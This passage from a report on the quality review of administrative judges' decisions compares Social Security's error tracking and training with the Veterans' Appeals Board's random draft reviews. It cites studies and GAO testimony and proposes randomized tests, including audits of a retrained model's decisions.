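| Council decisions that sent a case back to a judge | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Court decisions sending cases back, as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

The first row suggests that the judges improved, but the Council decides which cases to send back. The courts are a more independent check, and most of the improvement there disappeared in 2014. The agency's inspector general did find quality problems in a falling share of the decisions it identified, from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. But the agency had also reduced some judges' caseloads, so training may not explain all of that improvement. Ray helped build the Council's system and won an award for his work there, which is another reason for caution.

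The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, provides a much stronger test. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for an extra review by experienced attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. Because the selection was random, researchers could compare the reviewed drafts fairly with the rest. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison using data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

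The researchers blame the program's conflicting aims. The Board used the reviews both to correct errors and to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, and finding more errors would have lowered that rate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), the Board reported accuracy of 91% to 95%, but when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters. Veterans probably appealed the weakest decisions, so this contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The random comparison avoids that problem, and *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes from it that the reviewed cases "fared no better". Ames had been in charge of the reviews.

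The Board's method had changed little in this respect by November 2023, when Curda testified to Congress for GAO (*VA Disability Benefits*, 2023). The Board was sampling about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate its yearly accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. But its reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", so a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise while still leaving out other errors. Judges could also ignore the reviewers' memos. Over the previous three fiscal years, the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings well enough. The Board had not fully analyzed the causes.

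Social Security recorded the reasons for errors and trained the judges who made them, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that this approach works and the veterans' approach does not. The Social Security figures only compare one year with another, and the courts' figures are mixed. Social Security could test its training properly by giving it first to a random half of the judges who make a particular error and checking whether they make it less often than the other half. A company could test a retrained model similarly, by using it for a random half of new cases and auditing a sample of the decisions from each half.
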